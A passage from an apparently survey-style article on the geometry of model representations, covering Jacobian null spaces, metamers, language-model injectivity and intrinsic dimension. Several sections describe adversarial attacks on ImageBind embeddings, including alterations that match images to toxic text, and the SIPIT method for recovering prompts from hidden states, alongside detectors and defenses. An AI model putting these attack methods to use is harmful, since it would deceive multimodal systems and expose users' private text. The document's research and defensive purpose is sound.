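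For these measurements they used the local directional Lipschitz constant. For a direction u of length 1, this is the smallest L such that

‖f(x₀ + βu) − f(x₀ + αu)‖ ≤ L |β − α|

for all α and β up to some small size. In the three-input example it is 3, 0.1 and 0 along the three axes. Salman and colleagues estimated it by running the encoder at nearby points. This can only give a lower bound, since a steeper stretch might lie between the points, so the estimates describe the model's behavior without certifying anything.

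For one ImageNet photograph, they computed the whole Jacobian and found that a few singular values were far larger than the rest. The measured constants along the singular directions agreed well with the singular values, which means the linear approximation holds for small steps around that photograph. They then measured three kinds of direction:

| Direction | Sensitivity relative to a random direction |
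|---|---|
| Random, within the null space (10,000 directions) | About 1/100 |
| Random, in the whole input space | 1 |
| Along the path of the matching procedure | About 100 |

The matching path is thus about 10,000 times as sensitive as the null space. To first order, the null-space values should be exactly zero, so the nonzero values must come from curvature or rounding. Tests along the 10,000 directions confirm that the embedding is nearly flat over short steps, but they are local and can't show how far the flat stretch extends.

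Linear algebra limits how small or large the ratio of 100 could have been. If all 1,024 singular values were equal, the most sensitive direction would be about 12 times as sensitive as a typical random one. If a single singular value accounted for everything, the factor would be 388, as it was for the linear score under a gradient attack. About 15 equally strong directions, with the rest negligible, would give a factor of 100. This order-of-magnitude estimate is rough, and the Jacobian may also change as the matching path moves away from the original image. But the estimate is consistent with the few dominant singular values, and suggests that around this photograph the encoder responds strongly to only a tiny fraction of the possible changes.

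### Matching images to texts

ImageBind places texts in the same space as images, so the procedure's target can also be a text. A follow-up paper, *Unaligning Everything* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024), replaced f(x_tg) with the embedding of a short toxic comment. It used 992 comments of one, two or three tokens and reported a 100% success rate for each length. The mean Euclidean (L2) distortion was 0.98 for one-token comments, 0.83 for two tokens and 0.47 for three.

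The largest change to any single input number averaged 0.09, 0.07 and 0.03 for the three lengths, well above the usual max-norm budget of 4/255 ≈ 0.016. The changes are small on average but concentrated in places. The reported sizes are hard to reconcile with the paper's image-quality scores, which average 43 decibels for these comments on ImageNet. That average corresponds to a change of about 1.8 brightness steps per input number, or a Euclidean length of about 2.7 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The distortion figures may use a different scale, but the changes would be difficult to see by either measure.

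A match counted as successful if ImageBind, choosing among the comments, matched the altered image to the intended comment. This is a fairly weak requirement, because the image's embedding only has to be closer to the target text than to the other texts, and may still be some distance from it.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, had already measured how close such an attack can get. They call an altered image or sound an "illusion" if it seems unchanged to people but has an embedding close to an input of the attacker's choice in another modality, such as text. Their attack minimizes 1 minus the cosine similarity, using projected gradient descent within a max-norm budget. They paired 100 ImageNet images at random with labels such as "A photo of a dog" and attacked ImageBind. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine similarity c corresponds to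 a straight-line distance of √(2 − 2c), which gives the distances here:

| Image and text | Cosine similarity | Approximate distance | Images classified as that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image, its own label | 0.29 | 1.19 | 67% |
| Unaltered image, random label | 0.09 | 1.35 | 0% |
| Altered by up to 1/255, random label | 0.57 | 0.92 | 93% |
| Altered by up to 4/255, random label | 0.87 | 0.51 | 100% |
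| Altered by up to 16/255, random label | 0.96 | 0.30 | 100% |

ImageBind places an image far from its own label and only slightly closer to it than to a random label, but this difference is enough to classify two thirds of the images correctly. An attack that changes each pixel value by at most one brightness step brings the image much closer to a false label than it was to the true one. The encoder can therefore map inputs that are visually indistinguishable from ordinary photographs to regions that ordinary photographs apparently do not reach. A survey of natural images would miss these regions.

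The same attack works on sounds. ImageBind never trained on pairs of sounds and texts, and the two line up only because both line up with images. Yet with a budget of 0.05 on the sound's input values, every attacked recording received the false label. The attacker can exploit this indirect alignment as easily as the alignment between images and texts.

An adversarial image can fool one application but not another that uses the same embedding, because applications differ in how close the embedding must be to the target. Zhang and colleagues also attacked ImageBind by querying it repeatedly, without access to its gradients. This attack reached a similarity of only 0.26, which was enough to fool classification 98% of the time. But when they fed the embeddings to an image generator, none of the generated pictures had the target as their top label. With more queries, the similarity rose to 0.37,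 and 38% of the pictures did.

### Altered images and natural ones

The church and the boy with the fish have nearly equal embeddings only after an invisible alteration to the church. Because the altered church is a valid input, this proves that the encoder maps some very different-looking inputs to almost the same point, but it doesn't show that any unaltered photographs share an embedding. The 67% accuracy on unaltered images is evidence that such collisions are not frequent, since the classifier couldn't separate unrelated photographs if their embeddings were usually the same.

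The matching pairs in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* also depend on an optimized image, so they don't show how often ordinary inputs collide either. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) discussed the same issue for earlier networks, whose first layers preserve most of an image even though adversarial noise can fool the full network. It suggested that these findings are compatible because such noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images.

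The space around an adversarially altered image (an illusion) differs measurably from the space around an unaltered one. Zhang and colleagues compared the embeddings of 100 images before and after ordinary edits such as blurring, JPEG compression and mirroring. Averaged over six kinds of edit, the similarity between the two embeddings was 0.88 for unaltered images and 0.37 for illusions. Mirroring alone gave 0.97 and 0.40. Mirroring a natural photograph hardly moves its embedding, even though it changes almost every pixel, by far more than any perturbation budget allows. Many of the changes that affect the embedding least are large and structured in this way, and a Jacobian can't reveal them because it only covers tiny steps.

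Even random noise can move an altered image's embedding away from where the alteration put it. In the follow-up, Salman and colleagues observed that matched images are much more sensitive to Gaussian noise than the originals. They used this to build a detector that adds noise to an image, classifies it again, and flags it if the label changes. In *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024) used the same detector on a robot navigation system after altering a few of its stored camera images so that it planned a route of their choice.

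On average, only 0.7% of the squared length of a random step lies in the normal space, whether the image is altered or not. So if noise changes the label of the altered image much more often than that of the original, the encoder must be steeper or more strongly curved around the altered image, or the embedding must lie closer to a decision boundary. Salman and colleagues also report that the singular values of the original and altered images have notably different distributions. A Jacobian measured at a photograph can therefore be wrong for a copy that people can't tell apart from it.

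The fragility also helps defenders, up to a point. JPEG compression reduced the success of the ImageBind illusions from 100% to 5%, but Zhang and colleagues raised it to 88% by including an approximation of JPEG in their attack. These illusions were also more stable under other edits, with an average similarity of 0.78. The defense in *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) passes each input through a generative model several times and combines the results, which reduces the attack's success on ImageBind to nearly zero. Because the adapted attack largely overcame JPEG compression, it is important to test this defense against an attacker who optimizes against the generative model too.

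### Linear pieces or a curved surface

Salman and colleagues make a stronger claim about the space than their local measurements support. They describe it as "large piecewise linear subspaces" in which different images share a representation. Their argument assumes that the model's units are ReLUs, which would keep the encoder linear until some unit switches on or off. The null space at one image would then stay valid across a whole region, and the regions would meet at their boundaries. They acknowledge that the softmax that computes attention weights makes this only approximate.

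The activation functions are a further problem. ImageBind's image encoder is a vision transformer, and the standard version of that design uses GELUs instead of ReLUs. CLIP, BEiT and Swin also use GELUs or a close approximation. A GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its slope changes smoothly, from about −0.08 at z = −1 to 0.5 at 0 and 1.08 at 1. An encoder with such units isn't divided into regions where it is exactly linear, so its Jacobian can change with every step.

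Changing the second output in the three-input example to 0.1x₂ + 50x₃² shows how much this can matter. At x₃ = 0, the Jacobian is the same as before, with the third axis in the null space. But a step of 0.01 along that axis now moves the output by 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005, five times as far as an equal step along the second axis. At the end of the step, the output changes at a rate of 1 along the third axis, so that axis is no longer in the null space.

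Most of this local description also holds for encoders without ReLUs. The count of null-space dimensions applies to any encoder that has a Jacobian. If the rank of J stays constant around an image, then by the constant rank theorem, the nearby inputs with exactly the same representation form a smooth surface with as many dimensions as the null space. This surface is generally curved, so a straight line along the null space leaves it, and an algorithm that follows the surface has to keep recomputing the Jacobian. Salman and colleagues found that the embedding changed roughly linearly between one image and its altered version. This supports the linear approximation along that short line, but it doesn't show that there are large flat regions.

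A separate difficulty is that singular values depend on the input metric, because they compare the output change with the size of the input change. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which one max-norm change larger than 0.3 leaves an image looking much the same, while another smaller than 0.3 makes it visibly different, so no single cutoff can separate harmless changes from meaningful ones. They know of no input metric that matches similarity of meaning across all tasks, which they see as a basic obstacle to certifying embeddings. A pullback metric avoids pixel distance by measuring an input change by how much it changes the model's output, so it can't show whether the model distinguishes the right inputs.

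### Changing the output metric

In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) tested how much the output metric matters in two small language models, GPT-2-small and Qwen3-0.6B. A language model turns each token of its prompt into a list of numbers, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. Only certain lists correspond to real tokens, but the model can run on any such list, so it has a Jacobian.

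A nine-token message to Qwen3 has 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 input numbers, and the output has a score for each of 151,936 tokens. Although there are more outputs than inputs, the Jacobian J has a large null space, because all the scores come from a single list of 1,024 numbers in the model's last layer. J therefore has at most 1,024 nonzero singular values, and its null space has at least 8,192 dimensions. The full matrix would have about 1.4 billion entries. Cavanagh and colleagues never computed it, because forward-mode differentiation gives the product Jδ for one direction δ in a single pass through the model.

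The Euclidean metric adds up the squared changes in the probabilities. The Fisher metric divides each squared change by the probability itself:

‖δ‖²_F = Σ (dpᵥ)² / pᵥ

where pᵥ is the probability of token v and dpᵥ is its first-order change. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and a small edit to the prompt moves 0.0001 of probability from one to the other. The Euclidean length of the change is 0.00014, whatever the starting probabilities were. The Fisher length is 0.0002 if both tokens started at 0.5, but 0.0032 if one of them started at 0.001. By the Fisher metric, a rare token becoming 10% more likely is a much larger event than a common one becoming 0.02% more likely.

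The choice of metric matters in practice because it can change which words in a prompt count as the most sensitive. The Fisher metric has a mathematical advantage when the whole distribution matters. For a small change, half the squared Fisher length equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Cavanagh and colleagues wrote messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and picked 200 of them. They replaced one token at a time to get 50 variants of each message, which gave 255,000 pairs of prompts per model. For every pair, they computed several distances and the divergence between the model's outputs. They then compared each distance with the divergence using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put a message's pairs in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

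| Distance between two prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between the inputs | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Euclidean pullback, measured at one prompt | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Fisher pullback, measured at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Euclidean pullback, added up along the path | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Fisher pullback, added up along the path | 0.84 | 0.91 |

For the last two rows, they measured the pullback metric at six points on the straight line between the prompts and combined the results into a length. The Fisher output metric consistently gave higher correlations than the Euclidean one, but only by 0.03 to 0.05. Measuring the Jacobian along the whole path instead of at one point raised the correlation by more than 0.4.

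No output metric is best for every purpose. Part of the Fisher metric's lead also comes from the test itself, which uses the divergence that the metric approximates as its yardstick. When Cavanagh and colleagues instead used the distance between the models' final internal representations, the matching Euclidean pullback did best on Qwen3, though only narrowly ahead of one based on angles.

Measuring at one point was not enough because sensitivity changes along the path between two prompts. Near the middle of the path, it was about four times as high as at the ends on GPT-2, and about 1.6 times as high on Qwen3. The points between the ends are mixtures of two tokens and don't correspond to any real text. On a subset of 40 messages for Qwen3, increasing the number of points from six to eleven raised the Fisher correlation from 0.83 to 0.87.

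The path measurement shows that the local measurements add up to roughly the right total, but it has no practical advantage as a prediction. It takes six passes through the model, including one on the edited prompt, and a single ordinary pass on that prompt gives the exact output. Saving computation would require measuring only at the original message and predicting the effect of each edit from there. On GPT-2, this gave a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.06 for plain Euclidean distance. On Qwen3, it gave 0.22, compared with 0.21 for Euclidean distance.

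One of the Qwen3 messages was "someone stole my card can you shut it down". Replacing "you" with the French "Vous" made the model answer entirely in French, which was the largest change in output among the 50 variants. The Fisher length along the path ranked this edit second, but the same metric measured only at the original message ranked it 26th.

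## Finding different inputs that share a representation

An input image for ImageBind has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or 1,204,224 bits. Its embedding has 1,024 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 32 bits each. There are therefore 2^1,204,224 possible images but at most 2^32,768 possible embeddings, so on average at least 2^1,171,456 images share each embedding.

Exact collisions must therefore exist, but the count doesn't determine which images collide. The number of possible embeddings still has 9,865 digits, far more than enough for every photograph anyone will ever take to have its own, so in principle all the collisions could be between images of static. To learn what an equivalence class (the set of all inputs with the same representation) contains, researchers have to find some of its members.

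### Moving through an equivalence class

One approach is to start at a known input and move through its class in small steps. Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, do this with the pullback metric JᵀJ. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular input directions, and each eigenvalue is the square of the model's sensitivity in that direction. Their SiMEC algorithm tries to stay inside the class, while SiMExp tries to leave it. Both repeat the same four operations:

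1. Compute the Jacobian J at the current input and form JᵀJ.
2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of JᵀJ. The largest eigenvalue is λ.
3. Pick an eigenvector at random. SiMEC picks from those with eigenvalue zero, and SiMExp from the rest.
4. Move the input along that eigenvector, by 1/√λ in SiMEC and 2/√λ in SiMExp.

For the three-input encoder from the previous section, the eigenvalues are 9, 0.01 and 0. SiMEC moves the third input by 1/√9 ≈ 0.33, and the output stays the same. SiMExp moves the first or second input by 0.67, which changes the output by 2 or 0.067, respectively.

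This works perfectly only because that encoder is linear. In the curved version, whose second output is 0.1x₂ + 50x₃², the same SiMEC step changes the output by 50 × 0.33² ≈ 5.6, so the algorithm leaves the class immediately. Steps of 0.01 would cover the same distance in 33 iterations, each changing the output by at most 0.005, or 0.17 in total. Benfenati and colleagues acknowledge that small steps follow the class more reliably but take longer to cover the same distance.

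Each iteration also requires a lot of computation, because finding the eigenvectors of an n × n matrix takes on the order of n³ operations. For ImageBind's pixels, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per step, on a matrix with 22.7 billion entries. Because J has only 1,024 rows, the sensitive directions can instead be computed from the much smaller matrix JJᵀ. Subtracting a random vector's components along those directions leaves a direction in the null space. This would reduce the work about 20,000-fold, although computing J would still take 1,024 backward passes at every step.

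So far the experiments have used small models. Benfenati and colleagues ran SiMEC on a four-layer vision transformer for handwritten digits, where 1,000 iterations took an average of 339 seconds per image. On BERT, an early transformer for text, 1,000 iterations took nearly two hours per sentence. For comparison, they changed digit images by trial and error, checking whether the label stayed the same. This produced up to 36,000 images in 339 seconds, but only 19 on average remained after they discarded those with almost no variation in color. All 1,000 of SiMEC's images passed the same filter. This shows that the images are varied, but it doesn't show that they stayed in the class.

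Another difficulty is getting back to valid inputs. The algorithms change the lists of numbers that the model's first layer computes from pixels or words, and most such lists correspond to no real text. Benfenati and colleagues therefore clip the final values to the range found in real inputs and decode them into an image or a sentence. These steps change the numbers again, so the decoded input may no longer belong to the class. In a test on eight hateful sentences, the model gave some of SiMEC's rewritten versions a different label, though it generally gave the original label a higher probability for SiMEC's versions than for SiMExp's.

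SiMEC also can't reach every member of a class. The function f(x, y) = x² equals 4 on two separate lines, x = 2 and x = −2, and any path between them passes through points where f has a different value. An algorithm that keeps f constant therefore stays on the line where it started. The matching procedure of Salman and colleagues doesn't have this restriction, because it passes through inputs with other representations on its way to the target, but it finds only one member of the class per run.

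### Different content, same output

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes excessive invariance, in which an input changes so that people see something different but the model's output stays the same. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial change.

To make different images with exactly the same class scores, researchers built an image classifier that can run backward. It outputs as many numbers as it takes in and loses no information. The first 1,000 outputs, called logits, are the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The classifier ignores the other outputs when it classifies an image. To make a new image, the researchers combined the logits of one picture with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second picture but had exactly the logits of the first,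 and therefore the same probability for every class.

The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet test images, close to the 28.7% for VGG19, a standard network. Jacobsen and colleagues also found approximate matches of the same kind for ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backward, by adjusting the pixels with gradient descent.

They attribute this to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for putting enough information into the logits to predict the label, but not for using everything relevant in the image. To show this, they added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that gave away the label. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training images, but when they removed the pixel from the test images, it got 73.8% of them wrong. They then trained a second classifier to read the label from the ignored numbers, and trained the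 network to make that classifier fail. On the same test, this reduced the invertible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7%.

This evidence is less alarming for a foundation model than it looks, because logits are the output of one application and an encoder's embedding may contain much more. In the invertible network, the numbers that the final readout ignored still held nearly everything about the picture, so the information had reached the end of the network. On digits, a classifier that used only those numbers was more accurate than the logits.

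Defenses against small input changes can make excessive invariance worse, so certifying a model against larger changes is not always better. A certificate that guarantees the same answer for every change within a budget also covers any change within that budget that makes a 3 look like an 8 to a person. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports such changes for certified models. The models were provably robust to them, yet human labelers assigned the altered images to a different class.

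### Model metamers

In research on color vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. A model metamer is an input built to have the same representation as another input at some layer of a model, with no other constraint on what it looks or sounds like. Jenelle Feather and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study with human participants.

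The procedure works like the matching by Salman and colleagues, except that it always starts from random static and can match a natural image at any layer. A match at one layer carries over to all later layers, because they receive the same numbers. Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the model's response to it was much closer to its response to the original than expected by chance, and if the model gave both the same label. They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories, such as dog or chair, because metamers should remain recognizable if the model discards only what people also disregard.

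They tested ten image models. People could usually recognize metamers from the early layers, which still looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell from layer to layer, and by the last layers it was close to the 1 in 16 expected from guessing. Most of these late metamers looked like noise, although the models classified them as easily as the originals. The pattern was the same for two speech models, in a test with 793 possible words, and for four image models that learn without labels, as many foundation models do.

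The starting point of the search probably affects how these images look. An equivalence class in a space of 150,528 dimensions is enormous, and a search that starts from random noise may find a member close to that noise. When Salman and colleagues started from a photograph of a church, the result still looked like a church. Metamers therefore show that a class contains noise-like images, but not what a typical member looks like. Feather and colleagues note that their method may not sample a class evenly.

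Still, the starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the result also depends on the model. When Feather and colleagues used adversarially trained models, people recognized the late-layer metamers significantly more often, even though the search still started from static. Training on random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. But people still didn't recognize any model's late-layer metamers as well as natural images.

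Robustness itself does not seem to make a model's metamers more recognizable. Among 25 adversarially trained image models, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before shrinking the image, and the other began with filters modeled on the visual cortex. The first model's metamers were much easier to recognize.

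Other models usually failed to recognize metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 too. Across all the models, people tended to recognize the metamers that other models recognized. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network and not required by the task. Adversarial training apparently removes some of these peculiarities. Researchers have since used metamers to study other kinds of models, as in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). *MAME* uses human feedback to guide the search for metamers.

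### Metamers shared by several models

If the unrecognizable part of a metamer comes from one model's peculiarities, matching several models at once should remove it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sets of three or four networks, cycling through each set and taking ten steps to match each network in turn. It then measured how often about 25 other models gave the metamers the intended label.

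At 80% of the networks' depth, the other models classified 42% of the metamers correctly on average, compared with usually less than 20% in earlier experiments. The method worked best for convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters. A set of four ordinary transformers produced metamers that were neither natural-looking nor recognizable. Four adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other models often misclassified them. The transformer results are disappointing because most foundation models are transformers. Lukas and colleagues also judged recognizability with models rather than a new experiment on people.

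Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, worked on a larger scale, with 80 image networks from 15 design families. They first fitted each network to brain scans to predict how a person's visual cortex would respond to an image. They then made 9,000 metamers, each approximately preserving the predictions of every network in one family. A score of 0 means a metamer leaves a network's prediction unchanged, and −1 means it changes the prediction as much as an unrelated image would. The average score was −0.09 for networks in the family used to make the metamer and −0.41 for networks in other families.

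Transfer was often stronger in one direction than in the other. Metamers made for VGG networks preserved the predictions of other families fairly well, but metamers made for other families often changed VGG's predictions. MobileNet networks showed the opposite pattern. The asymmetry could be because VGG models distinguish more images, so that their equivalence classes fit more or less inside those of other models. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that family size may also explain part of it, since the families contained between one and 15 networks, and matching 15 networks is a stricter requirement than matching one. Their results concern predicted brain responses, which may leave out much of what the networks represent.

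### Why two prompts almost never collide

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts up to a given length. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard language model almost surely gives each of them a different representation, which is what "injective" means here. The representation is the hidden state at the last token, the list of numbers that the model uses to predict the next token.

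The proof looks at the model's parameters instead of its inputs. Take two different prompts s and s′, and let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where r is the last hidden state and θ stands for all the parameters. The two prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. A transformer combines sums, products, exponentials and other very smooth operations, which makes h a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.

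For example, suppose a toy model with two parameters, a and b, represents token number x as ax + bx². The representations of tokens 1 and 2 differ by a + 3b, so they are equal only if a = −3b. The parameters that satisfy this equation form a line in the plane of possible parameters, and a randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing on that line.

One setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different representations is enough to rule out the case where h is zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in the last token, the model can pass that token through. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy information from the first position where they differ. Developers set a model's initial parameters at random, so the probability of a collision before training is zero. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any of them collide is also zero.

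The last step is to show that training can't create a collision. Each update replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate and L is the loss. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, outside a set with no volume, this update can stretch and bend a region of parameter space but can't flatten it to zero volume. The parameters therefore still have zero probability of landing in the collision set after any finite number of steps.

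The theorem applies to both trained and untrained models, so it doesn't show how training arranges the space. A model could map every prompt to a different point and still arrange the points in a useless way.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and computer code, and compared all of the roughly five billion pairs. They found none in any model. The smallest distances were:

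| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

A harder test on two models added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. But Llama's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹ ten-token prompts, so the tests can't replace the proof.

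### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

If every prompt has its own hidden state, the state in principle identifies the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called SIPIT. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. It tries candidates for the first token until the model's hidden state matches the observed one, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it needs at most T × V trials, while a blind search through all prompts of that length might need Vᵀ.

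SIPIT uses gradients to try likely tokens first. On GPT-2, it exactly recovered all 100 prompts tested, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds, compared with more than an hour when trying tokens in random order. Some prompts were random tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense. It also recovered every ten-token prompt tested on versions of Mistral and Llama with parameters rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

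SIPIT needs a layer's hidden states at every position, while the theorem concerns only the state at the last position. Recovering a long prompt from that last state should be possible in theory, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient method. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also use the last layer's states at all positions, but they optimize a continuous stand-in for each token before choosing a real one. On ten-token prompts for GPT-2, considering more candidates for each token raised their exact recovery rate from 66.9% to 97.5%. Most of the errors were therefore near misses, not truly indistinguishable prompts. For privacy purposes, a service that stores hidden states is in effect storing its users' text.

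Other work extends the theorem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts also lead to different output probabilities. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) shows that activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its hidden states directly, almost surely produces states that match no prompt. This makes sense because prompts occupy only finitely many points in a continuous space. A complete description of a language model's representation space would therefore have to cover regions that no prompt can reach.

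### Rounding and minimum distances

Like many verification proofs, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers. Suppose a vocabulary has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, and the last hidden state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. Each token carries up to 17 bits, and the state holds 65,536 bits, enough for 3,855 tokens. Some prompts of 3,856 tokens must therefore share a state, with an average of at least 65,536 prompts per state. Many current models accept much longer prompts.

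As with images, the counting argument doesn't prove that any two sensible inputs collide, because most sequences of 3,856 tokens are gibberish. It also doesn't apply to the hidden states at all positions together, since each new token adds another 65,536 bits. This is one reason SIPIT's task is much easier than recovering a prompt from the last state alone.

The same reasoning explains why image encoders must have collisions while the theorem rules them out for language models. The difference comes mostly from numerical precision. The set of 8-bit images is also finite, so with unlimited precision even a single number could label each image differently. Nikolaou and colleagues leave the extension to vision transformers as an open problem.

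Even without rounding, the theorem only guarantees that two representations are not equal. They could be 10⁻³⁰ apart. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that the representations of certain pairs of prompts get arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, until they are equal at the computer's precision. Measurements on Gemma 7B also showed this effect.

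A simple case is an attention layer that averages its tokens. If the prompt is a 0 followed by 30 ones, the average is 30/31 ≈ 0.9677. With 31 ones, it is 31/32 = 0.96875. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, both are stored as 0.96875, so later layers can't use this number to distinguish the two prompts. A real model has thousands of other numbers that might preserve the difference. But such repetitive prompts are rare in ordinary text, so a test on Wikipedia articles and code would probably miss cases where the difference is lost.

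In practice, whether errors can make two representations collide depends on the separation margin, the smallest distance between any two representations in a set of prompts. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proved that if the margin is m, errors smaller than m/2 can never produce a collision, while larger ones can. This is because two points a distance m apart can meet only if at least one of them moves by m/2 or more. Rounding each of a representation's d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ moves the representation by at most √d × δ/2, so rounding cannot cause a collision if δ < m/√d. For Llama's 4,096 numbers, this means δ < m/64.

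Von Strauss searched for different prompts that share a hidden state in Llama 3 and Qwen models, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. No prompts collided at the models' normal precision or after the hidden states were rounded to 8 bits. When the hidden states were rounded to 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's parameters instead of its hidden states. Rounding the hidden states directly limits how many different states are possible, while a model with rounded parameters can still output finely graded numbers.

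The measured margins are less strict than the one in the theorem. To avoid outliers, von Strauss reports the distance below which the closest 1% of prompts fall, so some prompts may be much closer together than that. These margins stayed roughly stable from layer to layer relative to the length of the representations, so distances are larger in deeper layers mostly because the representations there are longer.

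Von Strauss also estimated how far the representation moves per changed token, and found that the lowest values fell as prompts became longer. This could mean that long prompts are harder to distinguish, but the measure may explain part of the decline. Two unrelated texts of 500 tokens differ in almost every position, so even if their representations are as far apart as those of two short texts, dividing by the number of changed tokens gives a much smaller figure. Comparing each long prompt with a copy that has only one token changed would be a cleaner test.

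Nobody has proved that injectivity survives training as developers actually do it. Low-precision updates and clipping, which caps the size of gradients or parameters, can in principle map different parameter settings to the same values, and von Strauss explicitly excludes them from the theorem. The margins showed no steady decline in a small GPT-2 trained from scratch, which is encouraging but covers only one small model.

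## Estimating the dimension and overall shape of the space

Metamers and colliding prompts show which inputs share a point in the representation space, but not how the points for ordinary inputs are arranged or whether they fill the space or only a thin part of it. Most research on these questions starts from the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved, that can have any number of dimensions.

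The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent directions in which it varies locally. Suppose a camera photographs a cup on a turntable, under a lamp with a dimmer. Each photograph contains 150,528 numbers, but only the angle of the cup and the brightness of the lamp can change. The photographs therefore lie on a two-dimensional surface inside a 150,528-dimensional space, and their intrinsic dimension is 2.

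### The two-nearest-neighbor estimator

Nobody knows the surface on which real data lie, so researchers estimate its dimension from distances between points. The TwoNN estimator from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius, so if the density of points is uniform near a given point, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds a value t with probability t⁻ᵈ. The second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of all points in two dimensions, but for only about one point in a million in 20 dimensions. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

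The average of ln μ is 1/d, so for n points the estimate is

d = n / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μₙ)

For example, take four points with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.05 and 1.3. The logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.049 and 0.262, which add up to 0.589, and 4/0.589 ≈ 6.8.

Four points are far too few, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 14.9. With 10,000 points the random error falls to about 1%, but a larger sample reduces the systematic error less. The formula assumes an even density out to the second neighbor, but in many dimensions even the nearest neighbors are far away. The 2018 paper's tests went up to dimension 20. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that TwoNN and a related estimator underestimate the dimension, and that the error grows drastically with the true dimension. An estimate of 20 could therefore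 come from a surface with many more dimensions.

### Estimates for large models

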